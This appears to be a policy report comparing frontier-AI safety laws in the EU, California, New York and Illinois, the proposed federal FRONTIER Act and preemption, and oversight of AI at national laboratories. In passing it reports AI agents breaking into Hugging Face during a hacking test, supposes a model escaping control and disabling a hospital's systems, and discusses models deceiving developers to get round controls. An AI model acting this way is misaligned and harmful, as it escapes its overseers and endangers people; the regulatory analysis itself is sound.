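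The EU law is weaker on internal use. Its duties generally depend on placing a model on the European market. The Act's preamble excludes models used purely for internal processes if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer that used a powerful model only for its own research might therefore have no duties to the Commission, while California would still expect a summary of any assessment of the risk.

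### The EU Code of Practice

The AI Act states its duties in general terms, and providers can use a Code of Practice to show how they meet them. This is co-regulation, because the statute sets the duty and industry helps write the detailed standard. Independent experts drafted the Code with contributions from about 1,000 participants, including developers, academics and campaign groups. The Commission published it in July 2025.

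The Code's chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories must consider four dangers in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They decide in advance how much risk they will accept, and they send the Commission's AI Office a framework and a report on each model. The chapter also turns "without undue delay" into deadlines for a first report:

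- **Serious disruption of critical infrastructure:** 2 days
- **Serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of model weights:** 5 days
- **A death:** 10 days
- **Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or to fundamental rights:** 15 days

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

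Signing the Code makes it easier for a company to prove compliance. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories keep to the Code, and it must take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. Meta, which did not sign, has to show by other means that it meets the same legal duties, and it can expect more questions. The Commission can still find that a signatory has broken the Act.

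### The four laws compared

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Threshold** | More than 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Same as California | Same as California | More than 10²⁵ operations for systemic risk; lighter duties for other general-purpose models |
| **Main duties** | Publish a framework and follow it; publish model reports; protect whistleblowers | Framework and model reports; register with the state | Framework from 2028; model reports; register; protect whistleblowers; annual outside audit from 2028 | Test models; assess and reduce systemic risks; secure the model; keep documentation |
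| **Incident deadline** | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| **Enforcer** | Attorney General | Attorney General; DIGIT for registration | Attorney General; the emergency management agency for registration | European Commission |
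| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **Models used only inside the company** | In the framework; confidential summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months | Same, but the state must agree to a different schedule | Same as New York | Mostly outside the Act |

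### The fine for a missed report

Suppose that in March 2028 a model escapes its developer's control and disables a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The developer finds out and deliberately does not report it to anyone. Its turnover in the previous year was €2 billion.

The calculation assumes that the developer trained the model with more than 10²⁶ operations and offers it in all three states and the EU. At an assumed exchange rate of $1.15 per euro, the company's turnover is $2.3 billion, well above the states' revenue threshold. The calculation also assumes that each authority treats the silence as a single violation and that the company has no earlier ones.

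| Law | Calculation | Maximum fine | Share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Fixed limit | $1 million (€0.87 million) | 0.04% |
| RAISE Act | Fixed limit, first violation | $1 million (€0.87 million) | 0.04% |
| SB 315 | Fixed limit, first violation | $1 million (€0.87 million) | 0.04% |
| EU AI Act | 3% × €2 billion | €60 million ($69 million) | 3% |

The EU's maximum fine is 23 times the three state fines combined. If the company repeated the violation, New York and Illinois could each fine it $3 million, or about 0.13% of its turnover. An attorney general might count the missed report, the missed 24-hour warning and the breach of the company's own framework as separate violations. That would multiply the state fines but still leave them far below the EU's maximum.

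The gap between the EU and state maximum fines widens as companies grow. At a turnover of €20 billion, the EU maximum would be €600 million, while the state limits would not change. For companies with less than €500 million in turnover, the EU maximum is a fixed €15 million, because that is more than 3% of their turnover.

In the earlier example of two rival companies, skipping a safeguard was worth $35 million to each. A $1 million fine would not change that decision even if the regulator caught every offender. A $69 million fine would, if the chance of receiving it were above about 51%. Bad publicity and lawsuits add to the cost of a breach in every jurisdiction, but a company that hides an incident hopes to avoid those too.

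### Enforcement so far

No developer is publicly known to have been penalized under SB 53 or the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The New York and Illinois laws are not yet in force.

In the best-known allegation, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. The group said that OpenAI's own framework required extra safeguards against misbehaviour by such a model, and that OpenAI had not applied them. OpenAI replied that the requirement covered only models that could also work independently for long periods. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous but said it was confident that it had complied with the law.

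A year earlier, this dispute would have been about whether OpenAI had kept a promise. SB 53 gave California's Attorney General a reason to take it to court, but he would have had to prove what OpenAI meant by a sentence it had written.

Another weakness is that SB 53's definition of a *critical safety incident* may not cover the hacking incidents of summer 2026. The definition includes only four things: access to or theft of model weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get round controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Nobody reported deaths, injuries or $1 billion in damage after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The fourth category might fit, but it excludes deception in tests designed to elicit it. The agents were taking a hacking test at the time,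 and it is debatable whether that exclusion applies to such a test.

So the law may not have required OpenAI to report the best-known AI incident of the year. New York and Illinois use the same definition, and a 72-hour reporting deadline doesn't apply to incidents outside it. The EU's Code fits such an attack better because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches without requiring an injury.

Outsiders can't yet tell how often developers report incidents. The states keep the reports confidential, and California's first summary, with names removed, is due after 1 January 2027. In February Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said it was too soon to judge the law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

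### Whether the laws only write self-regulation into law

Critics can fairly object that the state laws leave the most important decisions to the companies. Each developer chooses its own danger thresholds and safeguards, and no regulator has to approve them. Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because the bill relied on disclosure instead of prescribing technical measures, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

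Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause is a good test of the objection. SB 53 had been in force for nearly two months and did not prevent the change. The company had published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and continued to describe its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. A company can therefore keep its boldest promises out of the document that the law enforces. Even if the pledge had been in the compliance framework, Anthropic could have removed it by publishing the new text and its reasons within 30 days.

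The laws may also encourage vague promises. Suppose one company's framework promises to test whether each model can help with biological weapons before employees use it, while another's promises "appropriate" testing. If both companies skip the test, the first has plainly broken its framework, but the second can argue that it has not. If the testing deadline that Anthropic missed in 2024 had been in a framework under SB 53, admitting the delay could have exposed the company to a fine, and its lawyers might well have advised against setting one.

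The laws do add to a voluntary policy, though none of them sets a minimum level of safety. A company that ignores its framework can now face a lawsuit, even if no customer or investor lost money by relying on it. It also can't quietly delete a commitment or lie about its risks without breaking the law. Officials receive information about internal use that most companies had never published.

The EU law is harder to dismiss in this way. Signatories to the Code also set their own limits for acceptable risk, but the Act itself requires them to reduce systemic risks, and the Commission can decide that a company's limits are too lenient. The Commission's power depends on whether it has enough expert staff to disagree with the developers and is willing to fine or restrict large American companies.

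State lawmakers could add a minimum standard of their own. Wiener expects California to return to compulsory outside audits, which were in his earlier bill, SB 1047, but not in SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 after the industry objected. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that on 18 November 2026 Newsom's administration recommended safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies. If the legislature adopts such standards, California could penalise a developer for an unsafe practice even if the company's own framework allowed it.

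## A federal law and the states

California can set its own safety standards for AI developers unless Congress overrides them. Congress's power to override state law, called preemption, rests on the Supremacy Clause, which makes the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties the highest law in the country. By December 2026, Congress had not preempted state laws on frontier AI, although Trump had asked it to and members of both parties had drafted a bill that would.

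### Express, conflict and field preemption

In *express* preemption, Congress says in a law that states may not regulate a subject. Under the 1966 vehicle safety act, for example, once a federal standard covers some aspect of a car's performance, a state generally can't impose a different one.

*Conflict* preemption applies when a company cannot obey both a state law and a federal one, or when the state law gets in the way of what the federal government was trying to do. In the 1980s, federal rules let carmakers choose between airbags and other automatic restraints. A woman injured in a 1987 Honda later argued that local law had required the company to fit an airbag. The Supreme Court rejected her claim in 2000 because such a requirement would have taken away the choice that the federal rules gave carmakers.

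In *field* preemption, federal law covers a subject so fully that it leaves the states no room to regulate it. The Supreme Court held in 1983 that only the federal government may regulate the radiation safety of nuclear plants, but it still let California refuse to approve new plants because the state had given economic reasons. No federal statute covers frontier AI in that much detail, so field preemption is not yet available.

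A federal law can also set a ceiling or a floor for state rules. The vehicle standards are a ceiling, since states can't require more. The federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour is a floor, and California's minimum is more than twice as high.

### Executive Order 14365

The Supremacy Clause does not mention executive orders, so an order can displace state law only through a power the president already has. No statute gives him power over state AI laws. Agency rules can preempt state law, but only within the authority Congress has given the agency.

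A president can still sue a state, put conditions on some federal money, direct agencies to use their existing powers and ask Congress for a law. Trump tried all four in Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025. In the order, published by the White House as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he objected to "50 discordant" state standards.

The order gave the Attorney General 30 days to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Secretary had 90 days to publish a list of state AI laws considered "onerous". States with laws on the list would lose access to the part of a $42.5 billion broadband programme left over for purposes other than building networks. Other agencies had to consider whether they could refuse discretionary grants to states with such laws, unless the states agreed not to enforce them while receiving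 the money.

The order also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard for AI models, and the Federal Trade Commission to explain when its ban on deception overrides state law. White House advisers had to draft a bill for Congress that would not override state laws on child safety, data centres or the state's own use of AI. The order did not exempt laws on those subjects from its provisions on lawsuits and grant conditions.

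The task force could make several legal arguments, but none is certain to work against a frontier safety law. One is that a state law interferes too much with interstate commerce. The Supreme Court made this harder to prove in 2023, when it upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers in other states raise nearly all the pork that Californians eat. The First Amendment may be a better argument against disclosure laws. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report on how they moderated certain kinds of content. A company could argue that a duty to publish a safety framework is similar, though a framework deals with the company's product, not its view of other people's speech.

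The broadband condition has its own weakness, because an AI law has little obvious connection with rural internet cables. In 1987 the Supreme Court let Congress withhold some highway money from states with a drinking age below 21, partly because that condition was related to road safety. The order told officials to explain how differing state AI laws threaten the broadband programme, perhaps to establish such a connection. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, threatened to sue over the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

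### Colorado rewrites its law

Trump's order singled out only one state, Colorado. Colorado's 2024 AI Act dealt with "algorithmic discrimination", such as a hiring program that unfairly rejects older applicants, and not with catastrophic risk. According to the order, the act might force models to give false answers to avoid treating protected groups differently.

Both xAI and the Justice Department sued. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law based mainly on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements" (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

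The administration got much of what it wanted in Colorado without winning a case, but its order was not the only cause. Polis had signed the original act with reservations, and the legislature postponed it in August 2025, months before the order. The lawsuits increased the pressure on a state that already had doubts. California, New York and Illinois have shown fewer doubts, and New York and Illinois both completed their frontier laws after Trump signed the order.

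### The FTC's proposed statement

The FTC's statement was due in March 2026. On 1 July the commission voted 2–0 to ask for comments on a draft, and its argument runs as follows:

1. Federal law forbids companies to deceive consumers.
2. A company deceives them if it secretly distorts its AI's answers for ideological reasons when they expect accuracy.
3. A state law that forces a company to distort answers therefore conflicts with federal law.
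4. Federal law therefore overrides the state law by implication wherever the two conflict. The FTC (2026) gave Colorado's act as its example, although the state had already replaced it.

The third step is the weakest because deception depends on what customers believe. A company could tell its customers that it adjusts certain answers to comply with Colorado law. It could then obey the state without deceiving anyone, which would remove much of the conflict.

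Opponents also dispute the FTC's power to make the argument. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told the commission that it "cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has not displaced". EFF (2026) also objected that the FTC would violate the First Amendment by judging which AI answers are accurate enough. A policy statement has no legal force of its own. An agency uses it to tell companies how it reads the law, and a court can read the law differently.

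Even if the FTC's theory is right, it would hardly affect the frontier laws, which require companies to publish plans and report incidents, not to change what their models tell people. The law firm Spencer Fane (2026) notes that the draft statement does not object to blocking illegal content or preventing cyberattacks. In late November Broadband Breakfast still called the statement a proposal, and it was unclear whether the FTC's theory or the task force would produce a court ruling before Congress acted.

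### Attempts in Congress since 2025

Congress could decide by statute whether states may regulate AI, but it has repeatedly failed to agree on a provision. In 2025 supporters of preemption put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into a tax and spending bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. A second attempt, through the annual defence bill, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

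The White House published its own legislative framework on 20 March 2026. It argued that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security. It also argued that states should not punish developers when other people use their models to break the law. States could still enforce general child-protection laws, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

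In June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan proposed the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Their 269-page draft offered critics of state regulation a three-year ban on state rules for how companies develop models, in exchange for federal duties on the largest developers. States could still have regulated how people use AI. Two technology trade groups supported the draft. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, lists the AFL-CIO union federation and the campaign group Public Knowledge among its critics. The leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI thought the draft could not even serve as a basis for "productive dialogue".

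The sponsors then divided the draft. Eleven bills containing most of it passed the House Science Committee in July. The safety rules became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced on 23 July. They had narrowed the preemption clause, and Public Knowledge now supported them, according to a statement from Trahan's office on Capitol Releases.

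### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The bill sorts companies by size, and each larger class also has the duties of the smaller ones. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines the classes and their main duties like this:

| Class | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | A company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
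| Large frontier developer | Over three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements; hire an outside auditor every year; register; report on the risks of internal use, normally every three months |
| Very large frontier developer | Over three years, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a federally licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

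Much of this comes from state laws, but the bill fixes some of their flaws. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes any loss of control of a model, even if nobody is hurt, so it would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. The company in the earlier example, which hides a death at a hospital, could be fined $70 million for 70 days of silence, slightly more than the maximum under the EU law.

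The licensed verifiers are the biggest addition. An Illinois auditor checks whether a company has followed its own framework, but a federal verifier would also judge whether the framework is good enough. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours the bill, the Commerce Department would license verifiers and check their independence from the industry, though each developer would choose its own.

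A verifier would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh the expected losses from a catastrophe. Suppose the verifier expects $50 billion in benefits and estimates a 1% chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. It would still pass at a 4% chance, with an expected loss of $40 billion, though most people would find that chance alarming. The victims also might not be the people who benefited.

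The bill does not directly require a developer to follow the verifier's recommendations. The developer has 14 days to explain what it will do, and the verifier then gives an opinion on whether that is enough. The Commerce Department could write rules that make some corrections compulsory. It could also raise the bill's computing threshold but not lower it, so the law would not cover models below the threshold that become dangerous as training grows more efficient.

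If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use, in steps that the bill fixes in advance:

1. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. The company gets a chance to fix the problem first, unless there is no time.
2. The company has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and has to justify the order.
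3. A final order needs written findings and lasts 90 days. Each renewal needs new findings.
4. The company can challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington.

Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

Under this procedure, Anthropic would have received a clearer explanation of why Commerce restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June and what would end the restriction. LawAI, a legal research institute, cited the restriction as a reason to legislate soon, because officials had used powers not designed for frontier AI and given the company "no due process". But courts could not normally review a provisional order under the procedure, and the June controls lasted only 18 days, so they would have ended before a judge could consider them.

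The bill would also bar officials, including the president, from restricting a model in any other way on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. But officials who said they were worried about foreign spies could still use export controls, and the Pentagon could still designate a supplier it considered unreliable.

### The preemption clause

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas related to catastrophic risk: transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. This express ceiling on state law is narrower than the June draft's. States could still enforce general laws, protect children, regulate businesses that use AI and set conditions for their own purchases.

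The bill does not say what an obligation must be newer than to count as "new", so California could argue that SB 53 should survive because it is older than the federal law. The sponsors clearly disagree, since the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets.

The federal bill's limit on state law also covers more developers than its duties do. The limit protects anyone who builds an AI model, while the duties apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A company that trained a dangerous model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would not have to file a report under the bill, and no state could require one.

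The clause has no delayed start date, but developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks and longer to hire a verifier. For most of that year, states might be unable to enforce their own framework rules while no federal ones applied. Congress could fix this by keeping state laws in force until the federal duties begin.

However, the clause does not mention safety standards themselves. If California banned companies from releasing a model that failed a particular safety test, it would be regulating the release rather than just requiring a report or an audit. Newsom's proposed standards might therefore survive in part. Developers would probably argue that such a ban conflicts with the federal system of verifiers and emergency orders, and the courts would have to decide.

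### From ceiling to floor

On 19 November, after the Democrats' election victory, Trahan published an outline that would turn section 9 into a floor, overriding state laws weaker than the federal law and leaving more protective ones in force. The full text was still unavailable ten days later, when Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) described the change.

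The new text will have to specify how to compare a state law with the federal one. SB 53 gives companies 15 days to report most incidents, which is weaker than the federal 72 hours, but it protects whistleblowers, which the FRONTIER Act as introduced does not. A court that compared the laws one provision at a time could replace California's deadline and keep its whistleblower protection, while one that compared them as a whole would have to decide which provision matters more.

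According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December. The bill had gained 11 co-sponsors by mid-November, but in early December lawmakers still had not agreed on whether to override the states. If the bill has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January, it lapses and its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

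The next House will have other bills to consider. Crowell & Moring list one from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists, and one planned by Representative Ted Lieu that would require companies to be able to shut down their systems. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, will be a member and wants federal safety standards with independent checks, fines and whistleblower protections.

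### An invented audit law

Suppose a state requires every company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to hire a state-approved auditor every three months. The auditor checks how the company manages catastrophic risk and publishes a report. A company that refuses pays $2 million.

| Federal measure | Does the state law survive? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14365 | Yes, unless a court strikes it down | The Justice Department can sue, and Commerce can try to withhold broadband money |
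| FTC's proposed statement | Almost certainly | An audit does not change a model's answers |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced (ceiling) | No | Outside audits of catastrophic risk are one of the three areas closed to states |
| Trahan's November outline (floor) | Probably | Audits every three months are stricter than the federal schedule |

Small changes to the state law would alter these results. If it required an audit only every two years, it would probably also fail under the floor, because the federal bill requires large developers to have one every year. If the auditor could order a company to change answers that the state considered biased, the FTC could apply its theory to the law. Even under the ceiling, the state could probably refuse to buy AI from a developer that had not had the audit, because the bill does not affect state purchasing.

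### One national rule or many state ones

A frontier model is the same product in Ohio and Oregon, so a strict rule in one large state can affect users everywhere. Supporters of a national rule think Congress should set the rules because it represents people in every state. They also worry that separate state laws could slow American AI development. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who sponsors the FRONTIER Act, said that America should not "regulate ourselves into falling behind China" through fifty sets of state laws, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

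In November 2025, Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), estimated that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. The CCIA is a trade group whose members include Google, Amazon and Meta. More than 90% of the estimated benefit, about $561 billion, is extra tax revenue he expects if businesses adopt AI faster. Broadband Breakfast points out that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

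The estimate also concerns state AI laws in general. Wagener counted 131 that passed in 2025, out of 1,134 bills. The estimate is therefore poor evidence about the three frontier laws, which share most of their wording and apply to a handful of very rich companies. Those companies would still have to follow the EU's rules if Congress overrode every state.

Defenders of state laws reply that Congress has had years to act and has not. Brad Carson, whose group Americans for Responsible Innovation opposed the June draft, called state lawmakers "a backstop for tech accountability". Liz Shuler, the president of the AFL-CIO, refused to accept limits on states' efforts to keep workers safe. Neither offered a figure to compare with CCIA's, and the monetary benefit of preventing a disaster is hard to estimate.

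The FRONTIER Act is good evidence for letting states experiment. Its definition of catastrophic risk closely follows California's, its 72-hour deadline matches New York's, and its annual audit resembles the one in Illinois. Congress would have had much less to copy if the 2025 moratorium had passed. But the experiments can end once several states have tried a rule and it works, because filing the same report in several formats adds little safety.

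A federal ceiling is riskier than a floor because it makes everyone depend on one enforcer. If a future administration did not want to pursue AI companies, no state could use its own law instead. The FRONTIER Act reduces this risk by letting state attorneys general sue under the federal law, although they must stand aside if the US Attorney General brings a case. But state enforcement could not make up for weak federal rules.

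Congress reached a compromise in the Clean Air Act, which lets California set stricter emissions standards for new cars if the federal government grants it a waiver. Other states can copy California's standards but not write their own, so carmakers face two sets of rules instead of fifty. An AI law could work the same way, with one state allowed to go further than Congress. But that state would depend on keeping its waiver. In June 2025 Trump signed resolutions cancelling three of California's waivers, and the state sued.

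## National laboratories and federally funded AI research

A president can change how Los Alamos develops AI without action by Congress or a state legislature, because the federal government owns the laboratory. The president has less influence over universities, and it comes mostly from the conditions on federal grants.

### The operating contract

Contractors, including universities, non-profits and companies, run 16 of the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories, and federal staff run the other. The Department of Energy (2021) traces this arrangement to the Manhattan Project. The contractors can hire and pay scientists without following many of the rules for federal employees.

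The operating contract gives the government much more control than an ordinary customer has. According to *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (Gallo, 2026), the contractor gets special access to government data, staff and equipment. In return, it must avoid conflicts of interest and fully disclose its activities to the department. A contract lasts up to five years, and the department can renew it for up to five more at a time. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has operated under the same contract since 1964.

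Many of the detailed rules come from the department's own orders, on subjects such as cybersecurity and nuclear safety. An order binds a contractor once the department lists it in the contract. Suppose a president wanted every national laboratory to test new AI models for dangerous biological knowledge before researchers used them:

1. He would sign an executive order directing the Energy Secretary to require the tests.
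2. The Secretary would issue a department order stating what contractors must do.
3. A federal contracting officer would notify each contractor, which would normally have 30 days to report the effect on its costs and schedule.
4. The officer would add the requirement to the contract, with or without the contractor's agreement.
5. Federal staff would check compliance. A contractor that did badly could lose part of its fee and eventually the contract.

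The process would fail at the third step for Anthropic because it has no operating contract to change, so the president would have to find a statute that covers private labs. A later president could use the same steps to remove the requirement from the national laboratories.

### Who checks the laboratories

The department has an office at each contractor-run laboratory, where federal employees supervise daily operations, relying heavily on the contractor's own records. Gallo explains that since 2002 the department has moved from approving individual activities towards checking the contractor's internal monitoring system. The National Academy of Public Administration warned in 2013 that some of these systems were better developed than others. National laboratories therefore also partly police themselves, but federal staff are on site and have a right to inspect.

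Secrecy rules are another form of control. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is classified from the moment it is created, even at a private company. A laboratory that trained a model on weapons data would have to keep the model on classified computers. This would help protect the weights from theft, but few outsiders could judge whether the model was safe.

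The Energy Department's inspector general audits it from the inside and reports to the Secretary and Congress. The president can dismiss an inspector general, and in January 2025 Trump dismissed the department's and more than a dozen others without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. The president cannot dismiss the auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), who work for Congress. GAO put the department's contract management on its list of high-risk programmes in the early 1990s. In 2009 it narrowed the listing to major contracts and projects in nuclear weapons and environmental clean-up, which are still on the list.

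Government ownership has not prevented serious failures. Los Alamos closed for seven months in 2004, at a cost of $370 million, after staff mishandled classified data and a laser partly blinded a student. A laboratory with a federal budget and no commercial rivals can survive such a closure more easily than an AI company.

More supervision is not always better. In 2013 three think tanks from across the political spectrum complained that hundreds of federal site-office employees were delaying routine decisions. They wanted the Department of Energy to give laboratories more freedom and punish the ones that misused it, instead of imposing new rules on all of them after one laboratory's mistake.

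### The Genesis Mission order

The government's largest project to build AI for science is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched with Executive Order 14363 on 24 November 2025. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) compares its ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The order directs the Energy Secretary to build a shared platform of supercomputers, scientific datasets, AI models for particular sciences, and AI agents that can test hypotheses and automate research. The platform should also include tools for AI-assisted experiments and manufacturing.

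The order counts its deadlines from the date of signature, which gives these dates:

- **23 January 2026:** The Secretary proposes at least 20 scientific challenges for the mission, in fields such as biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors.
- **22 February:** He identifies the computing resources available.
- **24 March:** He chooses the first datasets and models, and plans how to add more data securely.
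- **22 July:** He reviews which laboratories have robotic equipment that AI could direct.
- **21 August:** He seeks to demonstrate a first working version of the platform on at least one challenge.
- **24 November:** He sends the president the first annual report.

Companies can join through cooperative research agreements, in which a laboratory and a company typically share staff, equipment and results. The Secretary must write standard terms for sharing data and models, and decide who owns discoveries, including those from AI-directed experiments. *The Genesis Mission* (Jamison, 2026) lists Anthropic, Oracle and Nvidia among the partners.

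The platform must meet federal standards for classified information, cybersecurity and suppliers, and the Secretary must vet its users. Outside partners must also follow export-control and privacy rules.

These terms mainly protect the platform from spies, thieves and hackers. The order does not specifically require anyone to test whether the mission's models could help make a weapon or might act against their users' instructions, though the Secretary could require such tests through the operating contracts. The annual report must cover six subjects, including scientific results and partnerships with companies, but not risks from the AI itself.

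LawAI saw the order as an opportunity to modernise oversight of research that could be used for harm, because AI, large datasets and automated laboratories are speeding up such research. The hacking incidents of 2026 make the omission look more serious, because the Genesis platform is meant to give AI agents access to powerful computers and, eventually, laboratory equipment.

### Progress in 2026

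In February, Darío Gil, the Energy Department official who directs the Genesis Mission, said that teams use AI to attack and defend its platform, then fix the weaknesses they find, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*. This is a sensible precaution against hackers, but it would not necessarily reveal that a model was giving a biologist dangerous advice.

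The department showed the platform at a summit on 22 July, a month before the deadline. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* reports that the demonstration was a recorded video, which disappointed some of the audience. The video showed a gateway where researchers can choose a frontier model and start using it without a separate purchase.

At the summit the department also announced awards to 278 teams from 342 institutions. The largest is for a three-year, $60 million project to build nuclear facilities faster and more cheaply. By 8 October the total had reached 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

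Money is the main constraint on the Genesis Mission. In November Gil said that a lack of funding was limiting its impact, although about 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion and companies had promised $2.5 billion, partly in computing power and access to models. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that both chambers of Congress rejected the White House's request to give the Energy Department's AI and quantum office $1.2 billion. A Senate draft would cap spending on Genesis work in three of the department's offices at about $468 million. Meanwhile the laboratories were running on the previous year's budget under a temporary law due to expire on 11 December.

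According to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Gil has also rejected reports that his office was diverting other research money to Genesis. The dispute matters to Congress, which can restrict how the department spends its money.

### Rules for the government's own AI

Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, contains the main rules for federal agencies that use AI. The rules are strictest for "high-impact" AI, which broadly means systems whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it and keep a human in charge. If the agency can't reduce the risks enough, it must stop using the system.

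The memorandum's rules are better suited to a program that helps decide who gets a benefit than to a research model. A laboratory could train a model with dangerous knowledge of chemistry without making a decision about anyone, so the model might never count as high-impact. The memorandum also exempts national security systems, which leaves out much of the AI work at the nuclear weapons laboratories.

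In its published plan for complying with the memorandum, the Department of Energy (2025) acknowledged fragmented data of inconsistent quality and difficulty getting enough specialised chips. Shortly after the September 2025 deadline, FedScoop could not find a plan or an AI strategy for nine of roughly two dozen large agencies.

The department also publishes an inventory of its AI uses. The plan and the inventory are self-assessments, so an audit would be better evidence of what the laboratories do. GAO found in 2023, under earlier rules, that 15 of the 20 agencies with inventories had submitted incomplete or inaccurate information.

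The Department of Energy says its policy on generative AI makes its chief AI officer responsible for innovation and adoption as well as governance. The same official therefore has to encourage researchers to use AI and enforce the limits on it.

### Company models in government laboratories

In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for researchers from the three nuclear weapons laboratories. In such a case the Department of Energy's rules determine who can log in, what data they can enter and whether the machine connects to the internet. The company's agreement with the laboratory determines what researchers may do with the weights. Through training, the company has already decided which requests the model will refuse, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how much trouble such decisions can cause.

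State law also has a small role. If a developer gives a new frontier model to a national laboratory's contractor, that would probably count as deployment under California's SB 53, and the developer would have to publish a report. But the Act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the developer's contract with a federal agency.

The Genesis gateway could instead give researchers access to a model that a company runs on its own servers. Researchers would then have to send their data outside the laboratory. The department could decide which data may leave, but it would depend on the company's security as well as its own.

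Since 2024, Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that oversees the weapons laboratories, to find out whether its Claude models could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Anthropic can't test this properly alone, because recognising a dangerous answer requires classified knowledge. The testers who have that knowledge can't tell the company everything they find.

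In 2025, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that did not reveal any secrets, and Anthropic used it to build a filter for nuclear conversations. The arrangement did not require officials to read customers' messages or Anthropic to see classified files. The filter was about 96% accurate in early tests on synthetic conversations.

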